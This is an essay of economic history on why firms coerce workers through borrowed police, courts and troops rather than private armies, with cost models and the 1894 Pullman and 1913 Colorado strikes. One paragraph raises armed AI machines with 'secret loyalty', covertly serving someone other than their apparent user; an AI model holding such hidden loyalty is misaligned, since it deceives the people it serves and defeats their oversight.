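# Why powerful firms have usually borrowed state force rather than building their own

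## What borrowing force means and why it should cost a firm less

Coercive force is the ability to compel people through violence, arrest or the threat of either. Firms have wanted it to break strikes, clear crowds from gates and railway lines, guard mines and pipelines, and hold land that others claim. Some have kept their own armed men, but more often, it seems, firms have turned to the police, the courts and the army. Economists and historians have offered several reasons why this should be cheaper. The question is open again because armed machines run by artificial intelligence may come to cost less than guards and soldiers and to obey more reliably.

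### Building, hiring and borrowing

A firm can obtain force in three ways. It builds force when it keeps armed people or machines under its own command. It hires force when it pays a private or illegal armed group that it does not command, such as a mercenary company, a gang or a militia. It borrows force when it gets police, courts or soldiers, acting under state authority, to serve its ends.

Force is borrowed if the people who supply it act with state authority. If they don't, it is built when the firm commands them and hired when a contractor does. If guards from an agency take their orders each morning from the mine manager, the mine has built a force, no matter who pays them. An off-duty police officer who stands at a factory gate in uniform, with the power of arrest, is borrowed force. If the same officer resigned and came back with a rifle as an employee of an independent security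 contractor, he would be hired force.

Borrowing takes three forms. One is capture, in which a firm influences the officials who decide how the state uses force. Bribes are the crude way to do this, but campaign money, friendly appointments and a shared view of who the troublemakers are can also work. Skaperdas (2001), in *The political economy of organized crime*, describes an extreme case. In 1996 the Mexican government, which distrusted its own police, put an army general, Gutiérrez Rebollo, in charge of its war on drugs. He had a record of important drug busts, but it then came out that the Juárez cartel was paying him and that the busts had hit its rivals in Tijuana.

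Contracting means paying openly for state force, such as by paying a fee for officers' time or reimbursing an army's costs. Deputising means giving a firm's own employees or recruits the legal powers of public officers. It is the form of borrowing closest to building, since the firm may choose and pay the people while the state adds little except legal authority. That authority matters a good deal because a deputy who seizes a striker and locks him in a shed can call it an arrest, while a company guard who does the same may be committing kidnapping.

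The German sociologist Max Weber gave the usual account of why the state's permission matters so much. In *Politics as a Vocation* he defined the state by the "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" that it successfully claims within its territory. On his account, other institutions and individuals have a right to use force only as far as the state permits. A deputy's badge is one such permission, and a private army without any permission directly challenges the state's claim. How much that challenge costs a firm depends on how close the state comes to having a monopoly. Konrad and Skaperdas (2006), in *The Market for Protection and the Origin of the State*, remark that no actual state has a full monopoly of force. They mention Russian republics and mafias over which Moscow had little control, and American inner cities where the authorities had little more.

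Legitimacy means legal or public acceptance of a use of force as rightful, which lowers resistance. The expected sanction on a firm is the chance that a state identifies and punishes it for using force, multiplied by the firm's loss if that happens. Deniability is the ability to hide one's role in an act, or to escape blame once that role is known. It lowers a firm's expected sanction because the state is less likely to identify the firm or hold it responsible.

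The cases from 1894 to the present bear on the claim that a firm that wants to coerce people will borrow force if the state can find and punish private armies and will lend its own police or soldiers on acceptable terms. The firm will build or hire its own force mainly where the state is too weak to punish it and unable or unwilling to help. A firm that kept an army in a well-policed country, even though the police were ready to act for it, would count against the claim. So would several firms that kept relying on governments that seldom helped when asked.

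### Force as a natural monopoly

Much of the economic argument goes back to Frederic Lane, a historian of Venice. In *Economic Consequences of Organized Violence*, Lane (1958) treated governments as enterprises that produce protection and collect payment for it, and he thought protection tends towards natural monopoly. A natural monopoly is an industry in which one supplier can serve a whole area more cheaply than several can. Water is the textbook case, because two water companies in one town would lay two sets of pipes. Competition in force is even more wasteful, because two armies in one valley each have to arm against the other, and the people who live there pay for both.

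Scale is the main reason borrowing force should cost a firm less. Kohn (2005) writes in *The Impact of Government on Economic Development and Growth in Pre-Industrial Europe* that specialists have an advantage in violence, as do larger forces, which can generally beat smaller ones or frighten them off. Lane noted that the efficient size has changed with warfare and transport. In much of medieval Europe, a ruler who governed more than one province faced disadvantages of scale. By the seventeenth century, a government could hardly keep even one province to itself unless its army was strong enough to conquer a kingdom. In the age of atomic weapons, he added, there was perhaps no natural monopoly smaller than the whole world.

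A company that raises its own army starts late and on a small scale, and it competes with a state that can arrest its staff. European states established this advantage deliberately. The historical sociologist Charles Tilly, building on Lane's work, described how the Tudors broke up the English lords' armed retinues and razed their fortresses, and how Cardinal Richelieu began the same work in France in the 1620s. By the later eighteenth century, most European monarchs had permanent forces far larger than any other armed body in their territories. A modern firm that raises a private army challenges an arrangement that governments took centuries to create, so it should expect them to oppose it.

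Lane's other idea was that protection is a business cost like any other. A merchant needs safe roads and seas just as he needs ships and warehouses, and he pays for them in taxes, tolls or bribes. Lane knew that a tax is an odd kind of purchase because the buyer is forced to make it, but he answered that force is a matter of degree. A town with one water supplier, or a patient with one hospital in reach, is not much freer to refuse. If one merchant's government protects him for 10 ducats a voyage while his foreign competitor has to pay 15 for the same safety, the first merchant keeps an extra 5 ducats that come from neither his ships nor his skill. Lane called this gain protection rent, and his collected essays, *Profits from Power*, tied much of his later reputation to the term. A firm wants cheap protection just as it wants cheap coal, and protection at public expense is about the cheapest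 it can get.

In most trades, competition would bring down a monopolist's price, but Konrad and Skaperdas explain why it fails to do so for protection. Rival sellers of protection mostly fight over turf instead of undercutting each other, and the merchants and farmers they offer to protect bear the cost of the fighting. In Konrad and Skaperdas's model, competition among protectors can use up everything that organised protection had saved and leave total output lower than it would be with no state at all.

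Tilly drew the less comfortable conclusion from Lane's picture that many governments are racketeers, if a racketeer is someone who creates a danger and then charges to remove it, because they have often provoked the wars and unrest against which they sell protection. He still thought that states differ from gangs in their legitimacy, which he defined, following his fellow sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, as the probability that other authorities will back up a given authority's decisions. A sheriff who clears a picket line for a firm will probably have the support of the judge, the governor and the sheriff of the next county, any of whom may arrest company guards who do the same.

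Lane asked how a government would behave if its citizens, a king, or its own managers owned it. Tilly pointed out that Lane had left out ownership by a dominant class, and expected that such a government would fit its protection to its owners' business interests. This is, in theory, the most extreme form of capture. Even if force is a natural monopoly, it doesn't follow that the single supplier will serve everyone in its territory alike.

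### Who pays while the force stands idle

Most firms need coercion rarely and at short notice. During a strike or blockade, a firm may need several hundred people at its gates for two or three weeks, then none for a year. Such irregular need makes it hard to maintain an armed staff. The firm must either recruit and train one and pay it through the quiet months, or hire armed strangers when trouble starts.

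Taxpayers already cover this cost, because the state needs police and soldiers all year to deal with burglaries, traffic and the risk of war. A firm that borrows some of them for a fortnight pays at most for that fortnight. If it borrows them by capture, it may pay no fee, only the cost of gaining influence. A town can similarly afford a fire brigade that no single factory could keep for its own fires. But nobody else gains from a factory's fire, whereas the strikers and villagers facing a police line have their own interests at stake and pay taxes for the police too.

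Each borrowed officer can achieve more than a private guard because people see state force as legitimate. Kohn notes that medieval and early modern rulers took care over the legality of their claims even though they commanded plenty of violence. This was partly because a king needed to use force less often, and so spent less on it, when his subjects and fellow rulers accepted his right to rule. Similarly, most people leave a factory gate when a police officer tells them to. They know they face prosecution if they fight back, whereas the law may side with someone who shoves a company guard. To clear the same crowd, a private force would need either more people or more violence, and more violence would make it more likely to be punished.

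This saving can shrink with use. People obey the police partly because they think the police belong to everybody. A force that repeatedly turns out for one employer may lose that standing in the district, and the employer then needs more officers, for longer, to do what a handful once did. None of the economic models includes a rate for this loss.

### Why armed guards are hard to hold to a contract

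A private force also may not do what the firm paying for it wants. In *Proprietary Public Finance*, the economist Stergios Skaperdas (2011) illustrates the problem with the security company Brinks. A shop can let Brinks's armed guards carry its cash without fearing them, because the shop can sue Brinks and the state can jail a guard who steals. Without courts and police, hardly anything except social custom would stop the guards from demanding more than robbers would have taken. Contracts ultimately rely on force for their enforcement, so a contract for force has nothing further to rely on unless some third party is stronger than the guards.

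He works the point out in a small model where each person is either a producer or a bandit. A producer has one unit of time, spends *x* of it guarding his goods, and produces 1 − *x* with the rest. The producer keeps a share *x* of what he makes, so he ends up with *x*(1 − *x*). That is largest when *x* is one half, which leaves him with a quarter of what he could have produced in perfect safety. People switch between the two occupations until bandits get the same quarter, at which point half the population are bandits.

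Suppose someone now hires guards and sells protection to the producers. With one guard for every four producers, the bandits disappear and total output rises from 25% of its potential to 40%. But the producers are no better off, because the guards' commander takes the whole gain and each producer still keeps only the quarter he can defend. If the commander is better at taking things than the bandits were, the producers do worse than before. In Skaperdas's illustration, they fall to 4/27 of the potential, or about 15%.

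A firm that pays for a private army without a strong state behind it is in the same position as these producers. The model also suggests a problem for firms in countries with strong courts. Courts will enforce a contract for lawful guarding, but not an agreement to beat strikers or seize a neighbour's land. The further a firm wants its guards to go beyond the law, the less the law can help keep them honest, and a guard who has committed crimes for his employer also has information he could sell.

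Bates, Greif and Singh (2002), in *Organizing Violence*, are a little more hopeful. They model a specialist in violence who deals with the same people repeatedly, and find a price at which she will protect property rather than plunder it. Their stateless cases, however, suggest that violence tends to rise with wealth. When wool made English land more valuable in the thirteenth century, magnates such as William Marshal spent their money on armed households to defend and enlarge their claims, and the countryside became more violent.

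Kohn adds that the problem gets worse as a force grows. Rulers had to hand power to local agents, who pursued their own ends. Because the business of violence is easy to split into smaller ones, many of these agents set up on their own, for example as feudal lords. Managers can know six gatekeepers by name, but a company with 500 armed men needs captains, and the men may follow the captains instead of the company.

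Governments that buy combat from private companies face a similar problem. Fredland (2004), in *Outsourcing Military Force*, analysed it using transaction-cost economics, which studies when an organisation should make something itself and when it should buy it. The answer depends largely on contractual hazards, the ways a supplier can let the buyer down that no contract foresees or no court can put right in time. Fredland concluded that these hazards sharply limit the use of private companies for combat and combat support, even for poor countries with weak governments and despite large potential savings. He saw a growing market for training and support. A HuffPost article on the same branch of economics uses the word "probity" for the contractor's loyalty to the client's purpose, which is what the buyer most needs and can least specify.

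The industry's history partly contradicts this view. *Outsourcing War*, a study of that history, found that between 1961 and the Iraq war private military companies grew from minor subcontractors into large firms that were central to the armies they served. It attributes the growth to a hybrid form of organisation, between a market purchase and an in-house department. So the hazards can be managed, at least by a buyer with its own army close by. Fredland was writing about sovereign buyers, and an oil company or a fruit grower is in a weaker position than any of them.

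A buyer of armed machines would also have to worry about their loyalty. An AI system has singular loyalty if its makers openly build it to obey one person or a small group. It has secret loyalty if it appears to serve its user but covertly serves someone else. The buyer would want to be sure that the machines were singularly loyal to it, but machines with a secret loyalty would look much the same from the outside.

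### What it costs to turn a court

Private armies are illegal in most places, but how much a law deters a firm depends on how it is enforced. *The Rise of the Regulatory State* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) models what happens when a firm can put pressure on the enforcers. The firm chooses whether to spend money on preventing accidents, and it faces a fine if it doesn't and somebody is hurt. It can also harm the judge or regulator through delay, smears, intimidation or money for political opponents. The official gets some benefit, *B*, from enforcing the law, such as a better career or a good conscience, and gives way once the firm can do him harm worth at least *B*. Acquiring that capacity costs the firm a sum *X*. When the fine is greater than *X*, the firm pays *X* to subvert the court instead, so even a very large fine never costs it more than *X*.

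*X* does not grow with the firm. A railroad with ten times the traffic does roughly ten times the damage and owes roughly ten times the fines, but the judge is no harder to intimidate. Subversion therefore costs less per unit of business as firms get bigger. Glaeser and Shleifer think this is what went wrong in the United States after the Civil War, when firms outgrew the courts that had been adequate for farmers and small workshops. They cite Charles Eliot, who noted in 1888 that one Boston railroad of modest size employed three times as many people as the Massachusetts state government.

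Rare and enormous penalties fare worst in the model. To see why, suppose a precaution costs $1m and cuts the chance of an accident from 10% to 5%.

- Under strict liability the firm pays for every accident, careful or not. The precaution saves it 5% of the fine, so the fine must exceed $20m before the precaution is worth buying.
- Under a negligence rule the firm pays only if it was careless. Carelessness then costs it 10% of the fine, and the fine must exceed $10m.
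- A safety inspector who catches careless firms half the time needs a fine of only a little over $2m.

If *X* is $5m, the firm will subvert the court under both liability rules but obey the inspector. The punishment for raising a private army is rarely imposed but enormous, so it strongly deters firms where courts are hard to subvert and hardly at all elsewhere.

The model is about accidents, and extending it to armed force is an inference. Glaeser and Shleifer say that it describes intimidation and legal tactics better than bribery. But the inference matters because the same *X* affects both sides of a firm's choice. It limits what the firm can lose by building force, and it is also something like the price of capture, since an official who can be brought to drop a prosecution can perhaps be brought to send the police. That price does rise with the stakes when two rich parties want opposite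 things from the same official, but strikers and evicted villagers can rarely bid. Cornelius Vanderbilt and Jay Gould each acquired judges and legislators in their fight over the Erie railroad, which ended in an open auction in the New York legislature that Gould won by bribing more members at higher prices.

Two outlaw businesses in Colombia provide a rough comparison of the strategies. The Medellín cocaine cartel, under Pablo Escobar, at first tried to appease the state and then made war on it. According to Skaperdas, the violence destroyed the cartel and led to the deaths of Escobar and many of its other leaders. The Cali cartel bribed police officers, soldiers, judges and politicians. It also secretly supplied money for the special forces that hunted Escobar down, and so used the state to remove its chief competitor. Cali's method worked for longer, but it failed after the cartel's funding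 of President Ernesto Samper's 1994 election campaign came to light. The outcry reduced the cartel's influence and it broke into fragments. At least 12 legislators went to jail for taking money and favours from the traffickers. A business that captures the state risks exposure much as one with a private army risks defeat, but exposure seems to come more slowly.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented, and no firm's accounts lie behind them. They put the separate arguments on one scale.

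Suppose a firm needs 500 armed people for 20 days a year, in a country with strong courts and competent police. If it builds its own force, it has to employ all 500 year-round at $60,000 each, which comes to $30m. There is a 5% chance that the state identifies and punishes the firm, costing it $1bn in fines, seized property and lost business, so the expected sanction is $50m. There is also a 2% chance that the force turns on the firm, through theft, extortion or a private war, at a loss of $500m, so the expected loss from disloyalty is $10m. The total expected cost of building the force is $90m.

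Now suppose the firm borrows police instead, at $800 a day for each officer. Using 500 officers for 20 days costs $8m. There is also a 20% chance that the state refuses to send them and the firm loses $50m to the stoppage, which is an expected loss of $10m. Borrowing therefore costs $18m, a fifth of the cost of building.

| Expected yearly cost, in $m (invented figures) | Strong state | Weak state |
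|---|---|---|
| Building: pay | 30 | 30 |
| Building: expected sanction | 50 | 5 |
| Building: expected disloyalty | 10 | 10 |
| **Building, total** | **90** | **45** |
| Borrowing: fees | 8 | 8 |
| Borrowing: risk of refusal | 10 | 40 |
| **Borrowing, total** | **18** | **48** |

In the strong state, the expected sanction accounts for most of the extra cost of building a force, and is nearly three times the total cost of borrowing one. Even without the sanction, borrowing would cost $18m and building $40m, because the firm must pay its own guards on idle days too. Each guard costs the firm $3,000 per day of use, against $800 for a police officer. Five hundred officers on the same salary would cost the public $30m a year. The firm's fees cover $8m of that, and taxpayers pay the other $22m in return for ordinary policing on the remaining 345 days. With the sanction included, building would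 match the cost of borrowing only if the firm needed its 500 people for 200 days a year.

A firm can also use no force and accept the stoppage, which costs $50m. In the strong state, that is $40m less than building its own force. A firm there that asks for police and is refused should therefore accept the loss or settle with the people at its gates rather than build an army.

Two numbers change in the weak-state column. The loss on punishment falls from $1bn to $100m, as one would expect in Glaeser and Shleifer's model if a firm in trouble could subvert the courts for $100m. This lowers the expected sanction to $5m. The chance of refusal rises from 20% to 80%, because the police are few, unpaid or afraid to go there, and this raises the expected cost of refusal to $40m. Building a force now costs $45m, and borrowing one costs $48m.

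Both changes are necessary for that result. With a weak sanction but helpful police, building would cost $45m and borrowing $18m. With a strong sanction and unhelpful police, building would cost $90m and borrowing $48m. A government therefore gives firms a reason to have a private army only if it both leaves such armies alone and fails to provide police help, as governments do in the sort of country where the banana company Chiquita paid an armed group.

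Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the weak-state result. Building's $3m advantage disappears if the chance of refusal is 74% instead of 80%. The result also assumes that the firm pays its fees whether or not the police come, as it would with a retainer or an advance bribe. If it pays only when they come, expected fees drop to $1.6m, borrowing costs $41.6m, and borrowing is cheaper again. The example also assumes that a private force always prevents the stoppage. If it fails one time in ten, building costs another $5m and becomes more expensive than borrowing. This suggests that in weak states the two costs are close enough for local details to decide which is lower, whereas in strong states no plausible change to a single number would reverse the result.

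The table includes fees but not what a firm spends to capture officials, which complicates the comparison. The officials who decide whether to send the police are often colleagues of those who decide whom to prosecute, so money spent on their goodwill lowers both the expected sanction for using a private force and the risk that the police will refuse to help. Borrowing would still cost less even if a firm had enough influence to reduce both to zero. A private force would cost $40m in pay and disloyalty, while the police would cost $8m, so a firm with that much influence would have the least need for its own force.

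The table also omits the risk that borrowed force will be disloyal. Skaperdas describes Mexican police agencies of the 1990s that ran protection rings, car theft and kidnapping for their own profit. A firm that invites such officers onto its property exposes itself to the crimes it is paying to prevent. If that risk were as great as with a private force, borrowing in the weak state would cost $58m. The table has no column for hiring force, which can save a firm the year-round wages and offer some deniability, but leaves it dependent on armed people whom it does not command and usually cannot sue.

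The largest omission is liability for what borrowed soldiers and police do. If they kill or torture people while guarding a firm's property, the victims may sue the firm, sometimes in the courts of its home country, where *X* is high even if it was low where the soldiers served. In the strong-state column, the expected liability would have to exceed $72m a year before building became cheaper, and a private force that did the same things would also bring lawsuits. In the weak state, the totals are only $3m apart, so the comparison would depend on whether a court blames a firm more readily for the acts of its own guards than for those of soldiers whose commanders answer to a government.

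## Railroads, federal courts and deputy marshals in Chicago, 1894

In the summer of 1894 the railroads that met at Chicago used almost entirely borrowed force to defeat the largest union in the United States. The dispute began at the Pullman Palace Car Company, which built luxury railway cars and owned the town outside Chicago where many of its workers lived. In the depression after the Panic of 1893, Pullman cut wages by about 25% but left rents in the town 20 to 25% above those nearby. About 3,000 employees struck on 11 May. Many of them had just joined the American Railway Union, which Eugene Debs had founded the year before and which had about 150,000 members. Pullman refused to arbitrate, so from 26 June the union's members stopped handling Pullman cars on every railroad. Within four days about 125,000 workers on 29 railroads had quit work, according to *The Pullman Strike of 1894* (Hannon,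 2010).

The railroads already had an organization that could fight the Pullman boycott. The General Managers' Association represented 24 lines with more than 221,000 employees, and had been working towards common pay scales since 1892. On 25 June its members resolved to resist "unitedly". They put John Egan in charge, opened recruiting offices in eastern cities and brought nearly 2,500 strikebreakers to Chicago. But they didn't have enough armed men to get the new crews safely to their engines.

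### Asking the city, the state and Washington

The General Managers' Association first turned to the police and the sheriff. The confidential minutes of its daily meetings include Egan's reports on his visits to them. Chicago's chief of police promised to protect every railroad in the city, though he warned that this would stretch his force to the limit. He offered to remove any policeman who refused to do his duty if the railroads supplied the man's badge number, and he asked them to feed officers posted too far from their stations to get a meal. The sheriff offered to deputize any men the railroads would guarantee as reliable.

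Help came more slowly outside the city. At Hammond, just over the Indiana line, a crowd of 500 or 600 stopped a train while a sheriff and about 30 deputies watched. When the railroad asked the governor of Indiana for troops, he asked why it had not gone to the federal authorities. At Cairo, in the far south of Illinois, strikers blocked Illinois Central trains for days while the company appealed to the mayor, the sheriff and the governor.

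The governor of Illinois, John Altgeld, later objected fiercely to federal troops, but the minutes suggest that the railroads went to Washington even though he was willing to help them. By 4 July soldiers had cleared the line at Danville, Altgeld had ordered troops to Decatur, and six companies of militia had reached Mounds, near Cairo. But his help came late and on his terms. At Cairo the adjutant-general, who was in charge of the state militia, first made a bargain with the strikers that let mail trains through but apparently did not cover freight.

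On 30 June the railroads' lawyers advised that the strikers were breaking both state and federal law, but that action under federal law would be "more speedy and efficacious". The US attorney general could also give orders to prosecutors and marshals in every state the lines crossed, whereas the managers had to plead with governors one at a time. A firm that can apply to several governments is more likely to get help. If two governments would each refuse one request in five, for unrelated reasons, both would refuse only one in 25.

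The Illinois Central sent 77 of its own armed men to Cairo, but decided that keeping them there would be dangerous and moved them to Fulton, Kentucky. It planned to bring them back as soon as a court had issued an injunction forbidding people to interfere with the trains. The company apparently thought its men would be more effective with a court's backing.

The railroads had a recent example of what could happen when a company relied on private guards. In July 1892 Henry Clay Frick, who ran Carnegie Steel, hired about 300 guards from the Pinkerton detective agency to retake the company's works at Homestead, Pennsylvania, from locked-out workers. No sheriff had sworn the guards in. They arrived by river on barges, fought the workers for most of a day and surrendered, and the crowd beat them as they came ashore. About ten people died. The governor, who had at first told the sheriff to manage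 with local men, then sent some 8,000 state militia at public expense. The militia occupied the town without a battle, and the company restarted the works under their protection with new workers.

### A lawsuit in the government's name

Richard Olney, the attorney general in 1894, had been a director of or lawyer for several railroads. On top of his $8,000 government salary, he was still drawing more than $10,000 as legal adviser to the Chicago, Burlington and Quincy, an arrangement he had cleared before taking office. On 28 June he told the government's lawyers in Chicago to seek an injunction against the union. He appointed Edwin Walker to advise them. Walker was general counsel of another struck railroad, the Chicago, Milwaukee and St Paul. Hannon adds that Walker had also just become counsel to the Association, and that he kept all three jobs. The professional rules of the time did not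 forbid this. Clarence Darrow, who left a railroad's legal department to defend Debs, said the government might as well have appointed the union's lawyer.

This form of capture looked mild. The officials who mattered had spent their careers seeing such disputes from the railroads' side, so the railroads did not need to bribe or threaten anyone the way firms do in models of subverted courts.

Judges William Woods and Peter Grosscup issued the injunction on 2 July. It applied to the union's leaders and to "all persons whosoever". Much of what it banned, such as wrecking signals, was already a crime. But it also forbade anyone to induce railroad employees to neglect their duties, even by "persuasion", so a telegram from Debs asking switchmen to stop work would break it. The union could not comply and still run a strike. The *New York Times* reported that the order's nickname, "a Gatling gun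 on paper", came from the bench.

The chairman of the railroads' legal committee told the managers that marshals would carry copies of the court order and read it aloud to any crowd. Anyone who kept obstructing the trains after that would be in contempt of court, and the marshals could arrest him on the spot and take him before the federal judges. Contempt cases required no jury, so the judges who had written the order would also decide whether he had violated it.

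Several railroads had been preparing their own injunction suits, and one had already won an order from Woods in Indiana. On 3 July the lawyers told the companies to bring no more. The government's suit protected 23 railroads, and the lawyers encouraged members elsewhere to get the local federal prosecutor to bring a similar one. Leaving the suits to the government saved legal fees, but it probably also appealed to the railroads because a worker who ignored the order would be defying the United States, which had an army, rather than his employer.

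### Deputies on the railroads' payroll

Olney had told the federal marshal to serve warrants with as many deputies as he needed, and the railroads found them. The United States Strike Commission, three men whom President Grover Cleveland appointed that July to investigate, counted 3,600 deputy marshals whom the Association and its railroads had selected. Debs (1904) reprinted the passage in *The Federal Government and the Chicago Strike*. The railroads armed and paid these men, who worked as railroad employees and federal officers at the same time. The deputies used their federal powers when their employers told them to or when they thought it necessary, and no government official directly controlled them while they did so. The Commission called this "a bad precedent that might well lead to serious consequences."

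The Omaha Daily Bee reported on 7 July that the Santa Fe railroad had promised to start trains at Kansas City with engineers and firemen sworn in as deputy marshals. A fireman would then be able to arrest anyone who blocked the track. Apart from the badge, deputising employees in this way is hard to distinguish from keeping a private army. Colorado's mine companies went a step further in 1913–14, when their guards enlisted as soldiers.

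The deputies' badges carried less weight with crowds than in court. At Trinidad, Colorado, a crowd disarmed 75 deputies who had come from Denver and tore down the judge's order posted there. At Blue Island, south of Chicago, people jeered at the injunction and let one mail train pass, then returned after dark and derailed five cars. According to *Labor's Big Fight*, a newspaper report from Blue Island dated 2 July, the deputies' own commanders called them "practically useless". On 6 July, about 150 federal and county deputies repeatedly charged a crowd in the Illinois Central yards at Kensington. The Omaha Daily Bee reported that two strikers were killed there.

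Some of the harshest criticism of the deputy marshals came from other public officers. Chicago's superintendent of police, Michael Brennan, called them "thugs, thieves, and ex-convicts" in an official report, and told the Commission that he had some of them in the county jail for highway robbery. Three newspaper reporters gave similar testimony, and two of them had seen more drunkenness among the deputies than among the strikers. Debs selected this testimony because it helped his case, but Brennan's force was also guarding the railroads and had no obvious reason to side with the union.

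The managers found that strikers could also use federal credentials against them. On 2 July the Baltimore and Ohio complained that two strikers had badly beaten one of its employees, and that the police had arrested the pair but released them because they produced credentials from the United States marshal.

People did not treat deputies as they treated policemen or soldiers, because few in the Chicago yards could have believed that a man the railroad had hired that week worked for the public.

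### Soldiers over the governor's objection

On 3 July, the day after the injunction, Walker came to the managers' meeting and told them that the government would send troops. He said the marshal, who would distribute them, would welcome suggestions from the railroads, since they knew best where soldiers were needed. The managers thanked him, hoped he would come every day, and made Egan the channel for their requests. The Rock Island had decided not to try to move anything at Blue Island until the soldiers came. Troops from Fort Sheridan, north of the city, got there about five the next morning, and within hours the railroad reported a clear track. In Colorado, 260 soldiers had gone to Trinidad after the crowd disarmed the deputies.

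Altgeld protested that the strike was a matter for the state and that Cleveland had no constitutional right to send the army. The mayor of Chicago, John Hopkins, said he could keep the peace himself. The troops came anyway, and about 4,000 state militia eventually joined the operation. The soldiers didn't immediately quiet the whole city. Two days after they arrived, arsonists burned thousands of dollars' worth of property at Kensington. But the regulars at Blue Island had succeeded in one morning where the deputies had failed for several days.

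The railroads had less control over the soldiers than over their deputies. They could suggest where troops should stand, but army officers gave the orders. However, the soldiers were disciplined, few strikers would fight them, and the railroads did not pay their wages.

### What the railroads and the public paid

Hannon puts the combined force at over 14,000. The last column of the table fills a gap for some of the deputies by inference.

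| Force | Size | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| United States Army | 1,936 | Federal government |
| Illinois militia | 4,000 | State |
| Chicago police | 3,000 | City |
| Extra deputy marshals | 5,000 | Railroads for 3,600; presumably the federal government for the rest |
| Extra deputy sheriffs | 250 | Presumably the county |

On these figures the railroads paid for about a quarter of the men and the public for the other three-quarters.

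The United States Strike Commission's *Losses and Crimes During the Pullman Dispute* reports that the railroads had direct costs of at least $685,308 for destroyed property, the hire of deputy marshals and incidental expenses. The Commission did not separate the three, but even if all the money had gone to the 3,600 deputies, each would have cost only about $190. The total was less than 1% of the Association railroads' net earnings of $102.7m in the year to June 1894.

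The railroads lost far more from idle trains than from deputies' pay, property damage and incidental expenses. The Commission estimated the lost earnings at $4,672,916, nearly seven times the other losses combined. If those earnings were lost over about three weeks, the railroads were losing more than $200,000 a day, and the other losses equaled about three days of lost earnings. A company losing that much each day has a strong reason to pay for force that ends a strike even slightly sooner.

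No matching total exists for the public's share. If each of the roughly 10,600 other men had cost $190, the most a railroad deputy can have cost, the bill would have been about $2m. The extra cost was probably lower, because the soldiers and police would have been paid that summer anyway, though Chicago's other districts had fewer policemen during the strike. The strike also cost workers on the 24 railroads an estimated $1,389,143 in wages and Pullman's employees another $350,000, and gunfire killed 12 people in and around the city.

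### The mails or the railroads

Cleveland defended himself in *McClure's Magazine* in July 1904. He argued that the federal government had to carry the mails and keep commerce moving between the states, and that it could protect these functions without waiting for a governor to ask. Debs replied within days that the government had been "at the beck and call of the railroad corporations". He said the mails were a pretext, and that "profound peace reigned" until the deputies and soldiers came.

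The Commission agreed that the strikers at Pullman itself had destroyed nothing and hurt nobody before 3 July, but Debs was wrong to claim that the strike was peaceful along the railroads. In the last days of June, railroad managers were already telling one another that a crowd had injured a signalman at Hammond, that three cars had been derailed on the St Paul line and that an engine crew had been beaten at Trinidad. By 1 July they had also reported that an express train had been derailed at Grand Crossing and that strikers had cut apart the New Orleans fast mail. The managers had an interest in making strikers look dangerous, but they had less reason to exaggerate in confidential reports to each other.

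Hannon's claim about the mails was better supported. He said the companies had deliberately attached Pullman cars to mail trains so that the boycott would stop the post. George Howard, the union's vice-president, testified that crews had offered to run any mail train without Pullman cars, but that the railroads refused to leave the cars off. Many lines were in any case still reporting their passenger trains on time. Cleveland's own article contained a letter in which Olney told Walker that he hoped to make the strike "a failure everywhere else" by vigorously asserting the government's rights in Chicago.

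The Commission's findings largely support Debs. They show that the government gave federal powers to men whom one side in the dispute had chosen and was paying. The Commission also found no evidence that the union's officers had taken part in violence or advised it, and it wrote of capital's determination to crush the strike rather than accept a peaceable settlement. *Report on the Chicago Strike*, Teaching American History's extract from the Commission's report, criticises employers who combine as they please and demand "that society and all its forces shall protect them".

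They did not confirm Debs's gravest charge, that the railroads had used deputies to start the riots and fires. Debs wrote that firemen were ready to swear they had caught men with deputies' badges cutting their hoses. The firemen never testified, because the trial they had come for ended early. Without their testimony, the accusation rests mostly on the fact that the violence helped the railroads, which is a reason for suspicion but doesn't show who lit the fires.

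Cleveland may well have believed that he was only protecting the mail. The railroads needed him to send soldiers, and his reasons made little difference to the strikers at Blue Island.

### In re Debs

A federal judge sent Debs and the other leaders to jail for three to six months, without a jury trial, for breaking the injunction. The government also tried them before a jury for conspiracy to obstruct the mails. That trial was going badly for the prosecution when a juror fell ill. Darrow offered to continue with eleven jurors, but the judge declared a mistrial, and the government eventually dropped the case.

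They asked the Supreme Court to rule their imprisonment unlawful, and in *In re Debs* (1895) the justices unanimously refused. Justice David Brewer reasoned that because the federal government could use force to clear obstructions from the mails and interstate commerce, it could also take the gentler course of asking a court to forbid them. Lyman Trumbull, a former senator who had helped write the amendment that abolished slavery, said the ruling "places every citizen at the mercy of any prejudiced or malicious federal judge".

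The decision made it easier for employers to borrow force in later strikes. In June 1894 the railroads' lawyers had been unsure which federal remedy would work, and a judge in California had felt he had to explain why he could grant an order without an exact precedent. After 1895 employers had the precedent, and the government had paid for the argument that established it. Courts kept granting such injunctions against strikes until Congress outlawed them in the Norris–LaGuardia Act of 1932.

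## Mine companies and the National Guard in Colorado, 1913–14

The coal companies of southern Colorado first used private guards against the strike of 1913 and ended it with soldiers protecting them. For several months, some men were both company guards and soldiers. About 9,000 miners stopped work on 23 September. They wanted the companies to recognise the United Mine Workers union, raise pay, weigh their coal honestly and remove the armed guards from the mines. The largest employer, the Colorado Fuel and Iron Company, dug 35 to 40% of the state's coal. John D. Rockefeller was its largest stockholder, and his son, John D. Rockefeller Jr., followed its affairs from New York. L. M. Bowers, the family's representative in Denver, ran the company with its president, Jesse Welborn.

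George West's *Report on the Colorado Strike* (1915) describes how the companies got the state's soldiers on their side. West wrote it for the United States Commission on Industrial Relations, a federal inquiry critical of the companies, and he did not hide his view that they had reduced many people in two counties to "economic and political serfdom". But he printed the executives' letters at length, and much of his most damaging evidence comes from those letters and from officers of the state's troops.

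### Company guards with sheriffs' badges

The companies armed first. In Huerfano County alone they had 326 armed guards before 1 September, while the earliest union purchase of weapons that Welborn could name was on 12 September. Colorado Fuel and Iron hired the Baldwin-Felts Detective Agency, which had fought strikers in West Virginia, to help recruit guards and set up machine guns at the main mines. The company's workshops built an armoured car for the agency's men, who mounted a machine gun on it. Smaller firms shared the expense. The World Journal, a Colorado newspaper, reported one mine official's testimony that he paid a cent per ton of coal into a fund for advertising and machine guns. His men each dug about 11 tons a day, so the fund cost him about 11 cents per man per day, compared with a daily wage of at least $2.80.

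These guards were a private force, but the sheriffs of the two strike counties deputised them, much as the federal marshal had deputised the railroads' men in Chicago. West described the sheriffs as the companies' political partners and wrote that they deputised hundreds of men they had never seen.

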